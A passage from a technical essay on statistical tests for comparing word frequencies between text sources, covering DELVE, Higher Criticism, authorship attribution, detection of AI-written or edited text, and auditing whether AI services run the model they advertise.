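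Making the reference corpus four times as long halves the questioned text required, until the reference length M is about as large as the vocabulary. After that, more reference text does not help, because the tester already knows the reference frequencies well enough. Ignoring constants, the requirement in the running example falls from about 4,000 questioned words to 2,500. For very large differences, with ε near 1, it falls from 464 to 100.

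Bhattacharya and Valiant proved their trade-off only for ε above p^(−1/12). With 10,000 words that means ε above 0.46, so the theorem does not cover the running example. It covers a difference of 0.2 only if the vocabulary exceeds 244 million words. Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, proved the same trade-off without this restriction. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) extends the lower bounds for unequal groups to very small error rates.

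### Weighting by word frequency

Both optimal methods keep common words from drowning out the rare ones, but they do so differently. Chan and colleagues divide each word's contribution by its total count:

$$Z=\sum_j\frac{(X_j-G_j)^2-X_j-G_j}{X_j+G_j}.$$

A word with counts of 60 and 40 contributes (400 − 100)/100 = 3, and a word with counts of 2 and 0 contributes (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Without the division, they would contribute 300 and 2. As in DELVE, a word that occurs only once contributes nothing. Dividing by the observed count also works when the texts have fewer words than the vocabulary, unlike the frequency weights that Cai and colleagues describe for DELVE. Bhattacharya and Valiant adapted this statistic to unequal groups. They explain that the numerator alone estimates the squared distance, while the division brings the result closer to the sum of absolute differences. They also tried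 it on real language data, where it helped judge whether two words are synonyms from the word pairs in which they occur.

Diakonikolas and Kane instead split each common word into many made-up ones. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of one source and 5% of the other. The tester replaces it with 600 made-up words and assigns each occurrence to one of them at random. The absolute differences between the sources still add up to 0.01, but the sum of the squared differences falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000017. Once no word is very common, the ordinary unweighted test is optimal again.

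Word frequencies in real text are very uneven, so the choice of weights makes a large difference. Under Zipf's law with exponent 1 (frequency proportional to one divided by rank), the most common word in a vocabulary of 10,000 makes up 10% of the text, the 100 most common words make up 53%, and ‖μ‖ is 0.13, which is 13 times its value in the running example. The table gives expected z-scores for two groups of 10,000 words with these frequencies, where the words that differ are 10% more frequent than average in one group and 10% less frequent in the other. The figures come from the formulas above, not from published experiments.

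| | All words differ | Only the 100 most common differ | Only the other 9,900 differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELVE, all words | 18.5 | 18.4 | 0.1 |
| DELVE, without the 100 most common words | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Weighted statistic of Chan and colleagues | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

On ordinary prose, the unweighted DELVE test depends almost entirely on the most common words. It is extremely sensitive if two models differ in their use of "the" and "of", but has almost no power if they differ only in the rest of their vocabulary. Removing the 100 most common words reverses this but discards more than half the text. Weighting is a compromise that does reasonably well in every column. In the running example, where all words are equally common, weighting lowers the expected z-score only slightly, from 1.41 to about 1.33.

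### Zipf's law and the normal curve

Keeping common words makes the test more sensitive but undermines its p-values, which rely on the ratio Σμ_j⁴/(Σμ_j²)² being close to zero. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the ratio instead approaches 0.4 as the vocabulary grows. The constant that scales the frequencies cancels out, leaving the sum of 1/j⁴ divided by the square of the sum of 1/j². These sums approach π⁴/90 and π²/6, so the ratio approaches 36/90. Cai and colleagues do not report this figure, which follows from the calculation above.

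Under Zipf's law, the most common word accounts for about 61% of the variance of T, and the five most common account for 89%. A similar calculation, assuming plenty of text, shows that a test at the 5% level raises false alarms about 6 or 7% of the time, which is tolerable. But a test at the 0.1% level raises them roughly 1% of the time, ten times as often as it should. This matters most to a tester who lowers the threshold to correct for many comparisons.

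Measured word frequencies support this conclusion. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared human texts from nine collections with machine-written counterparts. Over the 2,000 most common words, the exponent ranged from 0.87 to 1.07 for human text and from 0.83 to 0.98 for rewrites by Meta's Llama 3, and was 1.01 for ChatGPT's answers. Such exponents give a ratio between about 0.25 and 0.45. The exponent was lower for machine text than for human text in eight of the nine collections, so the most common words were slightly less dominant in machine text. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which covers models trained repeatedly on their own output, the exponent fell from 1.08 for human text to between 0.82 and 0.86 after ten rounds. Even that drop would lower the ratio only to about 0.25.

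Removing the 10 most common words is enough to lower the ratio to about 0.03, and removing the 100 most common lowers it to about 0.003. But removing 10 words also discards 30% of the text and lowers the expected z-score in the first column of the table from 18.5 to about 4.5, and removing 100 lowers it to 1.4. It is better for a tester with many separate texts to keep the common words and get the p-value by shuffling.

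### What removing common words costs

Removing common words suited Cai and colleagues, who were studying differences in what people wrote about. From the abstracts, they also removed words common in the field, such as "estimate" and "sample". *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that political scientists who study topics or positions discard frequent words as uninformative, while those who study authorship need them. *Computational thematics* (2023), a study of literary genres, removes the 100 most frequent words to weaken the influence of style. Authorship researchers often keep only the most frequent words, commonly the top 100 or 200 according to *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026).

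DELVE loses very little power when it tests only the most common words. In the Zipf example where every word differs by 10%, testing the top 100 words gives an expected z-score of 18.5, the same as testing all 10,000. The normal approximation is still unreliable with the short list, however, so the test needs shuffling or the exact variant of DELVE.

Experiments on human authors suggest that function words carry a large part of the signal but not all of it. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, 2025) trained a separate small language model on each of eight novelists' books and tested whether each model predicted new text by its own novelist best. With intact text, every model did. When they replaced all function words with a placeholder, the models reliably learned author-specific patterns for six of the eight novelists, and when they replaced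 all content words instead, for five. That difference was not statistically significant, and both conditions were clearly worse than intact text. These models also use word order, so the result applies only loosely to word counts.

*Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) found that hiding function words was among the most damaging changes for language models that identify authors. But the size of the effect for each kind of function word, such as prepositions, depended largely on how many words were hidden. Function words may therefore be useful mainly because there are so many of them, which also fits the power formula.

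Function word frequencies also change when people write with AI. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analyzed 14,262 papers from a leading human-computer interaction conference. They trained a classifier to tell papers from 2021–2023 from papers from 2024–2026, when authors could have used current AI tools. Using only the frequencies of 157 function words, it ranked a random later paper above a random earlier one 86.4% of the time. It did so 85.7% of the time using the 300 most frequent content words. When the papers were instead split at 2014, function words gave 58.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The study's figures also imply that the share of function words in a typical paper fell from 41.3% in 2023 to 36.8% in 2026, a relative drop of 11%, which is about the size of the differences in the examples above. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific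 Communication?* (2026) likewise reports that people use more function words than models do when they rewrite scientific text. Not all of the change at the conference comes from AI, because the shift toward longer words began in 2021 or 2022, before any of the authors could have used such tools.

Function words can reveal a text's topic, so Kosch and colleagues go too far in arguing that these words carry no subject matter and that the classifier therefore cannot be picking up a change in research topics. In *POSNoise* (2020), which presents a method for removing topic from texts, a classifier given only function words still identified the topic with accuracies of 56%, 35% and 70% on three collections. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, reports that function-word frequencies also vary with genre. It cites a study of blogs, tweets and Reddit comments in which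 function words were among the best features for recognizing authors across genres but were far from sufficient. Pronouns are a particular risk because a personal story and a product manual differ in their use of "I" whoever writes them. Some authorship researchers therefore remove personal pronouns and keep the other function words. A tester whose reference corpus comes from matched prompts has less reason to discard any function words.

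## Tests for differences confined to a few words

DELVE adds up differences over the whole vocabulary, so it works best when many words differ a little in frequency, as in the running example. But two models could also use nearly every word at the same rate and differ only in a few words. A sum hides such differences, because the random variation in thousands of unchanged words is much larger. Higher Criticism, a statistic computed from one p-value per word, is much more powerful in this case.

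### Why a sum hides a few large differences

Suppose a tester standardizes the difference for each of 10,000 words, so that a word with no real difference gives a random value with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If no word has a real difference, the sum of the squares averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. A single word with a real difference of 5 standard deviations adds an average of 25 to the sum, about a sixth of the sum's standard deviation. A test on the sum with a 5% false positive rate detects that difference only about 7% of the time.

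The tester could instead look only at the largest of the 10,000 values. Chance alone pushes it above 4.56 about 5% of the time, so a test with that cutoff also has a 5% false-positive rate, but it catches the same difference 68% of the time. *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows how this advantage grows with the number of comparisons, p. A lone difference must be about p^(1/4) standard deviations for the sum to detect it, but only about √(2 ln p) for the maximum. With 10,000 words these thresholds are 10 and 4.3, and with a million words they are 32 and 5.3.

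The advantage reverses when many words differ slightly. The table gives the power of both 5% tests for 10,000 words, assuming normally distributed differences.

| Words that differ | Size of each difference, in standard deviations | Power of the sum | Power of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7% | 68% |
| 10 | 4 | 31% | 97% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | 43% |

According to Arias-Castro and colleagues, the sum test is essentially optimal when at least about √p words differ (100 here), and the maximum test is essentially optimal when no more than about p^(1/4) differ (10 here). Neither is optimal in between. Higher Criticism is close to the best possible test whenever fewer than √p words differ.

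### One p-value for each word

Kipnis's procedure tests every word separately. Suppose a word occurs x times in the first text and n times in the two texts together. If the texts have the same word frequencies, each occurrence falls in the first text with probability q, which is that text's share of all the other words. The count then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The p-value is the probability that such a count B lies at least as far from its average, nq, as x does:

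$$\pi=P\big(|B-nq|\ge|x-nq|\big),\qquad B\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,q).$$

For example, a word might occur 12 times in one group of texts and 2 times in another group of equal size. The counts at least as far from the average of 7 are 0, 1, 2, 12, 13 and 14. Of the 16,384 ways to split 14 occurrences between two groups, 212 give one of these counts, so the p-value is about 0.013.

A p-value of 0.013 would be fair evidence if the tester had compared only one word. But among 10,000 words, chance alone could produce up to 130 p-values that small on average. A 5% test that relies on a single word therefore needs a p-value below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, which takes at least 19 uses in one sample if the other has none. Kipnis expects no single word to be that decisive in authorship problems.

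Higher Criticism pools the evidence by comparing the number of small p-values with the number that chance would give. It sorts the p-values from the smallest, π₍₁₎, to the largest, π₍ₚ₎, and calculates

$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_{i}\;\sqrt p\,\frac{i/p-\pi_{(i)}}{\sqrt{\frac ip\left(1-\frac ip\right)}}.$$

Suppose that 180 of 10,000 words have p-values of 0.013 or less, where chance would give 130. At i = 180, the formula gives 100 × (0.018 − 0.013)/√(0.018 × 0.982), or about 3.8. The test takes the maximum of this value over i because the tester does not know in advance whether the signal is in ten tiny p-values or several hundred slightly small ones. Kipnis takes the maximum over only the smallest 20% to 35% of the p-values and skips any p-value below one divided by the number of words, which made attribution slightly more accurate.

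The p-value at which the maximum occurs is the Higher Criticism threshold, and the words at or below it form a list of discriminating words. If the maximum in the example is at i = 180, the list contains 180 words, but about 130 words would be on it by chance alone. The listed words are therefore only candidates for real differences in frequency.

Common words dominate DELVE but not this score. If "the" occurs 600 times in one group of 10,000 words and 500 times in another, its p-value is about 0.002, not very different from the 0.013 for the word that occurs 12 times in one group and 2 times in the other.

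The score is the largest of many z-scores, so the tester needs a cutoff from simulation or shuffling, not from a normal table. In Kipnis's version, the z-score for the i-th smallest p-value cannot exceed about √i. A single word therefore cannot produce a high score by itself, however much its frequency differs, and a test on the smallest p-value is better at detecting such a word.

"Higher criticism" originally meant the study of the origins of texts, especially the Bible (Faigenbaum-Golovin, Kipnis and colleagues, *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis*, 2024). The statistician John Tukey used the term in class notes at Princeton in 1976 for a way of judging many significance tests at once. Donoho and Jin developed the idea in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). They proved that, in a standard model of rare differences, it succeeds wherever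 the likelihood-ratio test does, even though it can be computed without knowing how many differences there are or how large they are.

### The phase diagram

Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, worked out how rare and how weak the differences can be before the method fails. They use two parameters. The first, β, sets how many of the p words in the vocabulary differ, which is p^(1−β). With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, β = 1/2 means 100 words differ, β = 3/4 means 10, and β = 1 means one. The second, r, sets the size of the differences. The square root of each differing word's frequency changes by √(r ln p / 2n), where n is the total word count of each group. Using the square root makes a given r equal to the same number of standard deviations for any word that occurs often.

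A plot of r against β is called a phase diagram. A curve divides it into a region where the error rates of Higher Criticism go to zero as the vocabulary grows and a region where the test does no better than guessing. For words that occur often in both groups, the curve is

$$\rho(\beta)=\begin{cases}2\left(\beta-\tfrac12\right), & \tfrac12\le\beta<\tfrac34,\\[2pt] 2\left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34\le\beta\le1.\end{cases}$$

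The table converts this curve, and the corresponding one for rare words, into word counts for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The entries are the average counts at which a test starts to work. The theory describes very large vocabularies, so a real test would need somewhat larger differences.

| Words that differ | Higher Criticism: count needed against 100 in the other group | Smallest p-value: count needed against 100 | Higher Criticism: count needed if the word is almost absent from the other group |
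|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | just over 100 | 119 | just over 0 |
| 40 | 120 | 124 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 133 | 133 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 170 | 170 | 13.3 |

When 10 or fewer words differ and all of them are frequent, a tester loses nothing in theory by looking only at the smallest p-value. For rare words, this holds only when about two or fewer differ. Donoho and Kipnis's printed formula for that last range contains an error, so the 13.3 comes from solving the underlying condition. They simulated a vocabulary of 100,000 words, with 10 million words of text per group for the frequent case and 10,000 for the rare case, and the measured power supported the predicted curves. For frequent words, no test based on the same p-values can do better than Higher Criticism. For very rare words, they suspect a better test exists.

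A large reference corpus helps most with rare words. If a word occurs 3 times in a questioned text of 10,000 words and never in a reference corpus of the same length, the p-value is 0.25. If the reference corpus instead has a million words and contains the word 10 times, the p-value falls to about 0.0003, because the expected count in the questioned text is then only about 0.1. The gain is smaller for frequent words. Exact knowledge of the reference frequencies halves the r required, so with 10 differing words the count needed falls from 133 to about 123.

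### When each test wins

Higher Criticism has the advantage when the number of words that differ in frequency is far below √p. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that DELVE is less powerful in this case because it does not use the fact that most words do not differ. They suggest, but do not develop, a variant based on the largest standardized contribution of any one word.

When at least about √p words differ, DELVE's power approaches 100% for differences of the size in the phase diagram. According to Donoho and Kipnis, Higher Criticism's power also approaches 100% when more than √p words differ, so DELVE's advantage is in detecting differences too small to appear on the diagram. If all 10,000 words are frequent and differ very slightly, the best single cutoff on the p-values has an expected z-score about 81% as large as the sum's, and Higher Criticism loses a little more by searching for that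 cutoff.

DELVE's advantage is much larger when words are rare. In the running example with 10,000 words per side, the average word occurs once in each sample. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six occurrences, all or nearly all in the same sample. Chance alone would produce about four such words, but the Higher Criticism formula uses 500 as the expected number. The real difference between models A and B adds too few such words for Higher Criticism to detect, whereas DELVE detects the difference 41% of the time.

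A tester who does not know how many words differ can run both tests at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%.

### Kipnis's authorship experiments

Kipnis first applied the method to *The Federalist*. The vocabulary combined Hamilton's 1,500 most-used words in the essays with Madison's, excluding names and numbers. When he compared all of Hamilton's known essays with all of Madison's, 378 words fell below the threshold. He separately compared each disputed essay with both corpora, calibrating by ranks, and assigned all 12 to Madison. Mosteller and Wallace had reached the same result, but Kipnis's method did not require a hand-picked word list.

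The theory of rare differences assumes that fewer words differ than the square root of the vocabulary size, which is at most 55 here because the vocabulary had at most 3,000 words. Unless most of the 378 words are there by chance, Hamilton and Madison differ in far more words than that. Higher Criticism may have succeeded here more because it treats common and rare words equally than because few words distinguish the two writers.

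A larger experiment used 11,050 works from Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, by 488 authors, each with at least 10 works of at least 10,000 words. (The Kipnis preprint gave 11,669 works.) Kipnis split the works into ten parts and tested each part in turn, using the other nine as the reference corpora and assigning each work to the author with the lowest Higher Criticism score. The table shows the share of correct attributions for three vocabularies of the most common English words.

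| Method | 250 words | 1,000 words | 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher Criticism | 79.1% | 83.3% | 85.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 72.4% | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| Pearson's chi-square | 71.8% | 74.7% | 71.7% |
| Cosine distance | 52.9% | 55.3% | 57.1% |

A random guess would be right 0.2% of the time. The lead over the likelihood ratio shrinks from 6.7 to 2.2 percentage points as the vocabulary grows. The comparison did not include DELVE. The works averaged 74,000 words, so these accuracies do not apply to essays or emails.

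The texts in the English part of PAN 2018, a public authorship contest, had only 600 to 1,000 words. Each author had seven known texts, which came from different domains than the questioned texts. Kipnis counted the 3,000 most common words, word pairs and word triples. His method was right for 75% of the texts with 5 candidate authors, 77.5% with 10, 50% with 15 and 43% with 20, compared with 20%, 10%, 7% and 5% for guessing. He reports that these results correspond to an average F1 score, a measure that combines missed and false attributions, of 0.75, the second best in the contest. That score is hard to reconcile with accuracies that average 61%.

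Faigenbaum-Golovin and colleagues used the method to sort 50 chapters of the Hebrew Bible, with a median length of 590 words, among three groups of writings that scholars consider distinct. The results agreed with the scholars for 84% of the chapters. The researchers report that the method can find a signal in as few as 10 to 30 words.

### Whether the selected words mark authors or topics

Topic is the main alternative explanation for any difference in word counts, but Kipnis argues that the words with p-values below the threshold mostly reflect the author. Like Mosteller and Wallace, he relies on topic words varying more from text to text than an author's habitual words do. He measured this variation by taking the square root of each word's rate in each text, then dividing the standard deviation of these values across an author's texts by their average. Across 1,000 pairings of a text with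 a corpus, the words with the smallest p-values varied least on average. The pattern was stronger when the text and the corpus had different authors.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure also depends on how common a word is. In essays of 2,000 words, a perfectly steady word that occurs 20 times per essay scores about 0.11, and an equally steady one that occurs twice scores about 0.35. Common words also reach small p-values more easily because they supply more occurrences. Some of the pattern would appear even if the method did not favor steady words.

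The binomial test can also select topic words such as "war", so a tester should check the selected words for them, even if the reference corpus comes from matched prompts.

### Telltale words in AI text

Higher Criticism is suited to detecting a model that overuses a few words that people seldom write. Suppose there are ten such words in a vocabulary of 10,000, and the model uses each of them 10 times per 100,000 words while people almost never do. According to the phase diagram, detection requires about 5.6 occurrences of each word, which takes roughly 56,000 words of model text and as much human text, or more than 100 essays of 500 words from each source. With 40 such words, about 22,000 words from each source would be enough. A tester who already knows the overused words can count them and needs much less text. Higher Criticism is useful when they are unknown, for instance because the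 model is new, and it also produces a preliminary list of them.

A single 500-word essay is too short for this. Each of the ten words would occur 0.05 times on average, so most essays by the model would contain none of them.

### Finding a few edited sentences

Word counts also fail when a person has changed a few sentences of a machine-written article. If an article has 50 sentences of 20 words and an editor replaces five, only 100 of its 1,000 words are new. Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, applied Higher Criticism to sentences instead of words. Each sentence gets a score from a separate language model, which assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it:

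$$\mathrm{score}(S)=-\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\log_2 P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

A sentence's log-perplexity is low when its tokens are easy to predict. Sentences by AI models tend to have lower log-perplexity than sentences by people. The p-value of a sentence is the share of sentences of the same length, written by the suspected model, that score at least as high. A small p-value suggests that the model did not write the sentence. Higher Criticism combines the p-values to decide whether the article contains any edits. If it does, the sentences with p-values at or below the Higher Criticism threshold are suspect.

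Kashtan and Kipnis inserted human-written sentences at random places in machine-written texts on the same subjects, using Wikipedia introductions, news articles and scientific abstracts. The test had some power when 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article were human-written, and more with longer articles or more edits. On longer Wikipedia-style articles, it was more accurate than both a test based on the smallest p-value and a classifier trained on numerical representations of whole articles. Classifiers trained on word frequencies were completely ineffective.

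Kashtan and Kipnis also had a person edit 18 machine-written biographies of authors, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. Editing raised every biography's Higher Criticism score. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, a test at the 5% level flagged 6 of the 18 edited biographies and none of the originals. With Phi-2, a newer model, it flagged 12 edited biographies but also 3 originals (17%). The cutoffs came from simulations that assume independent p-values, although neighboring sentences depend on one another. For 60 sentences, a score of 2.44 had a p-value of 0.02 in these simulations, while a normal table would give 0.007. They recommend setting the cutoff from complete unedited articles when enough are available.

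These results cover only text from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old. The method also requires a large sample of sentences from the suspected model in the same kind of text, and it skips sentences of about 10 tokens or fewer. For heavily edited articles, Kashtan and Kipnis suggest Fisher's method instead, which sums the logarithms of all the p-values. As with DELVE, a sum works better when there are many small differences.

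The reverse problem, detecting a few machine edits in a human text, is also hard. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o edited human reviews of scientific papers at four levels of intensity. Good detectors could distinguish the levels, but lightly edited reviews were still hard to detect.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an experiment with 81 participants on how much human editing changes machine text. Editing moved a machine draft toward the participant's own style, but the edited text was still closer to the model's writing than to what the participant wrote unaided.

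## Why two batches from the same model can fail the test

When a tester rejects the equality hypothesis, the two groups of texts have different average word frequencies. Both groups may still have the same author, because an author's word frequencies depend on the subject, the instructions and the kind of text. Experiments by Cai and colleagues on real texts show how large this variation can be.

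### How much one author varies

Cai and colleagues studied abstracts from four leading statistics journals, published between 2003 and mid-2012. For each statistician with more than one or two papers, they tested whether all of that person's abstracts shared one set of word frequencies. The z-scores had a mean of 4.52 and a standard deviation of 2.94. The mean corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in a million, so the typical statistician's own abstracts failed the test.

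Cai and colleagues also took the 82 abstracts of the most prolific author, who scored above 20, sorted them by year into nine groups and compared every pair. The 2004–2005 group stood out. They read the papers and found that the author had worked extensively in those years on bandwidth selection, the problem of how strongly to smooth a curve estimated from data. Some of the variation may also come from co-authors, since some of the abstracts are from joint papers.

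Online film reviews vary in a different way, because the subject stays the same while the writers and their opinions change. For the 500 most reviewed films in a collection of Amazon reviews, the z-scores averaged 19.97. Scores rise with the number of texts, so this figure does not show that reviews are four times as varied as abstracts. Among the 20 most reviewed titles, reviews of the science-fiction film *Prometheus* varied the most, and reviews of recordings by the comedian Jeff Dunham varied the least. Opinion also affected word choice. For one *Harry Potter* film, two-, three- and four-star reviews were similar to one another, while one-star and five-star reviews differed from them.

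Cai and colleagues removed the most common words, so the remaining counts mostly reflected subject matter. They also required more consistency from each author than a two-group comparison does. In a two-group comparison, two batches of varied texts can pass if both contain the same mix of subjects, but they may fail if the mix differs.

### Different prompts and topics

Suppose one model writes about two topics, using the 10,000 words of the running example. In the first topic, it uses half of the words 50% more often than average and the other half 50% less often. In the second topic, the halves are swapped. A word that is more common in the first topic has a frequency of 0.00015 there and 0.00005 in the second. If the first topic makes up 60% of one batch and 40% of the other, the word's average frequency is 0.00011 in one batch and 0.00009 in the other, the same as for models A and B.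 With 17,600 words per batch, DELVE would reject equality 80% of the time, even though one model wrote both batches.

Choosing the topics at random does not remove the problem. If each 500-word text is equally likely to be about either topic, two batches will rarely have exactly the same mix. DELVE corrects for the random choice of words within a text, but not for the random choice of texts in a batch. By the formulas for T and its variance, a 5% test would reject about 25% of the time in this example, and about 39% of the time with 1,000-word texts. Adding more texts does not help, because the test becomes more sensitive as fast as the difference between the two mixes shrinks.

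Instructions can matter as much as topics. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested whether resellers of AI services deliver the model they advertise. They repeatedly ask a model the same five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter, a number or a color, and compare how often it gives each answer with stored answers from the official service. They then changed only the model's settings and ran 100 audits for each change.

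Small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), often made GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash fail the audit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the audits under every small change. With moderate changes, such as a request for lowercase answers or a fixed data format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the audits. GPT-6 Sol passed none under any of the large changes. Some large changes, such as an instruction always to pick the first option, were bound to alter the answers, but an honest provider might easily make the moderate ones. The audit counts choices instead of words, but the same problem can affect word counts.

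The best remedy is to collect the reference corpus with the same prompts as the questioned texts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared students' chat messages with messages that two AI models wrote on the same topics. Laubrock grouped each student message with its AI counterparts and kept each group together when resampling or splitting the data, so that no result could depend on recognizing a topic. But the 300 messages formed only 61 groups, so they held much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The AI and human messages also differed in length, and Laubrock had to cut every message to its first 25 words. When the source of the questioned texts is unknown, the tester has to guess the prompts and cannot match a hidden system prompt.

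Counting only function words is an easier remedy. It reduces the problem but does not solve it, because these words also vary somewhat with topic and genre. It also discards the evidence in all the other words.

### Words that cluster within a text

Linguists call the tendency of a word to recur within a text burstiness. Statisticians call the result overdispersion, meaning that counts vary more than the multinomial model allows. Suppose a word appears in one text in ten, but ten times whenever it appears. If we draw two batches of 20 texts from the same source, the word could easily appear in one text in the first batch and four in the second, giving counts of 10 and 40. Under the multinomial model, a split at least that uneven between batches of equal length has a probability of about 1 in 42,000. But when five texts contain the word, a split between the batches at least as uneven as one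 to four happens by chance about a third of the time.

Two expressions can have similar overall frequencies but very different burstiness. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) gives the example of "new stdclass", a piece of program code, and "wonderful moment" in a collection of web text. According to *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015), burstiness is generally stronger for rarer words. This is another reason function words are safer than content words.

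Clustering too weak to notice in any one word can still invalidate the test. Suppose each word's rate varies from text to text, with a standard deviation equal to its average rate. For 500-word texts in the running example, this raises the variance of each word's count by only about 5%. Over 10,000 words, however, T then averages 0.05 instead of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the expected z-score is about 3.5 even though both batches come from the same source.

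The remedy is to compute the p-value by shuffling whole texts between the batches. This keeps each cluster intact, whereas shuffling individual words would break up the clusters and reproduce the multinomial model's error. Shuffling whole texts lowers the test's power. In the example with two randomly chosen topics and 500-word texts, the 5% cutoff for the z-score rises from 1.645 to about 3.8. If the models differ in ways unrelated to the topics, 80% power then requires about 29,000 words per side instead of 17,600. Shuffling also assumes that the texts in both batches were produced in the same way. It accounts for chance differences in topic mix, but if one batch is 60% about the first topic because the tester requested that mix, the test will still reject.

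### Many outputs from a few prompts

Outputs from the same prompt resemble one another. Gao and colleagues print three outputs that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 gave for one prompt about a book. All three describe a "collection of interviews" published by St. Martin's Press in 1988, while Meta's own release gave different publishers and dates. If a tester requested 100 such outputs, the word "interviews" would be common throughout the batch because of that one prompt.

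A model's outputs for the same prompt are extremely similar when it always chooses its most likely next token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times this way and got only 80 different outputs. Counting the words in all 1,000 runs would treat repeats of the same text as separate samples.

Suppose a tester collects 100 outputs from each of five prompts and compares them with 100 outputs from each of five other prompts. Each batch has 500 texts but covers only five subjects. To get a valid p-value, the tester has to keep all the outputs from one prompt together when shuffling texts between the batches. There are 252 ways to split ten prompts into two groups of five, and swapping the two groups gives the same test statistic, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The tester can lower this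 limit by adding prompts, but not by collecting more outputs per prompt.

If both batches answer the same prompts, the tester can instead shuffle outputs within each prompt. This allows far more arrangements, but the conclusion applies only to those prompts. Two models might answer 25 requests for encyclopedia text similarly and still write very different poems.

### Large samples and trivial differences

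A tester who can generate unlimited text can reject equality for almost any two sources, because the expected z-score grows in proportion to the amount of text. Suppose the word frequencies in two versions of a model differ from their average by only 1%, not the 10% in the running example, so that a word's frequency is 0.000101 in one version and 0.000099 in the other. With ten million words per side, the expected z-score is about 14. No reader could notice this difference, and it might come from a harmless change.

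Harmless changes of this kind are common. Karvonen and colleagues explain that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, which depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server is handling. Two honest providers running the same model can therefore produce slightly different text.

The usual remedy is to report a distance beside the p-value. In the running example, the squared distance between models A and B, divided by ‖μ‖², is 0.04. For the two versions that differ by 1%, it is 0.0004. These distances don't depend on how much text the tester collects. A distance has no natural cutoff, so the tester needs something to compare it with, such as the distance between two batches that one model wrote from different prompts. Estimating a distance well also takes more data than testing does. Gao and colleagues used an average of 10 outputs per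 prompt to test for a difference and 100 to measure it.

A tester can also widen the equality hypothesis to include every acceptable version of a model. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold using several honest installations on different hardware, so that ordinary rounding differences would not cause an alarm. This again makes the test less sensitive. For one Qwen model, a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from the differences between two kinds of graphics processor. Their method was more sensitive when both sides used the same hardware.

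### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing for cases where the tester controls the prompts. The tester sends the same prompts to the service being tested and to a trusted copy of the model, and compares only outputs that answer the same prompt. The two batches therefore have the same topics and instructions, unless the service adds hidden instructions.

The test uses a similarity score, called a kernel. If A and B are the two sets of N outputs, z stands for a prompt together with its output, and k(z, z′) is the similarity of two of them, the statistic is

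$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{z\ne z'\in A}k(z,z')+\sum_{z\ne z'\in B}k(z,z')\right]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{z\in A}\sum_{z'\in B}k(z,z').$$

This is the average similarity within each set minus twice the average similarity across the sets. The similarity is zero whenever the prompts differ.

The simplest version uses the one-hot kernel, which equals 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The statistic is the share of identical pairs within the first set, plus the share within the second, minus twice the share across the two sets. DELVE's corrected distance for two single texts has the same form, with words in place of outputs. The one-hot test is therefore a two-sample multinomial test in which each complete output counts as one word.

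A test that treats each whole output as a word has an enormous vocabulary. Llama 3 chooses from 128,256 tokens at every step, so more than 10²⁵⁵ different 50-token outputs are possible. Most are very unlikely, but even the likely ones seldom occur twice. Suppose two outputs to the same prompt that have agreed so far agree on the next token 70% of the time. With 25 prompts and 10 outputs per prompt, each batch has 1,125 pairs of outputs that answer the same prompt. About 790 pairs would match at a length of one token and 32 at ten tokens. At 50 tokens, the expected number of matches is 0.00002, so a test that depends on matches will almost always find none.

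Gao and colleagues instead recommend a kernel that counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token, so outputs that differ in one word still score as similar. In effect, the test compares the token frequencies at each position and adds up the squared distances. It can miss differences in how tokens combine. If one model writes "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, and another writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, the frequencies at each position are the same. But the kernel works much better than the one-hot kernel when samples are small. In their experiments, the one-hot kernel and two tests from the multinomial literature lost power rapidly as outputs grew from 1 to 50 tokens, while the recommended kernel lost the least.

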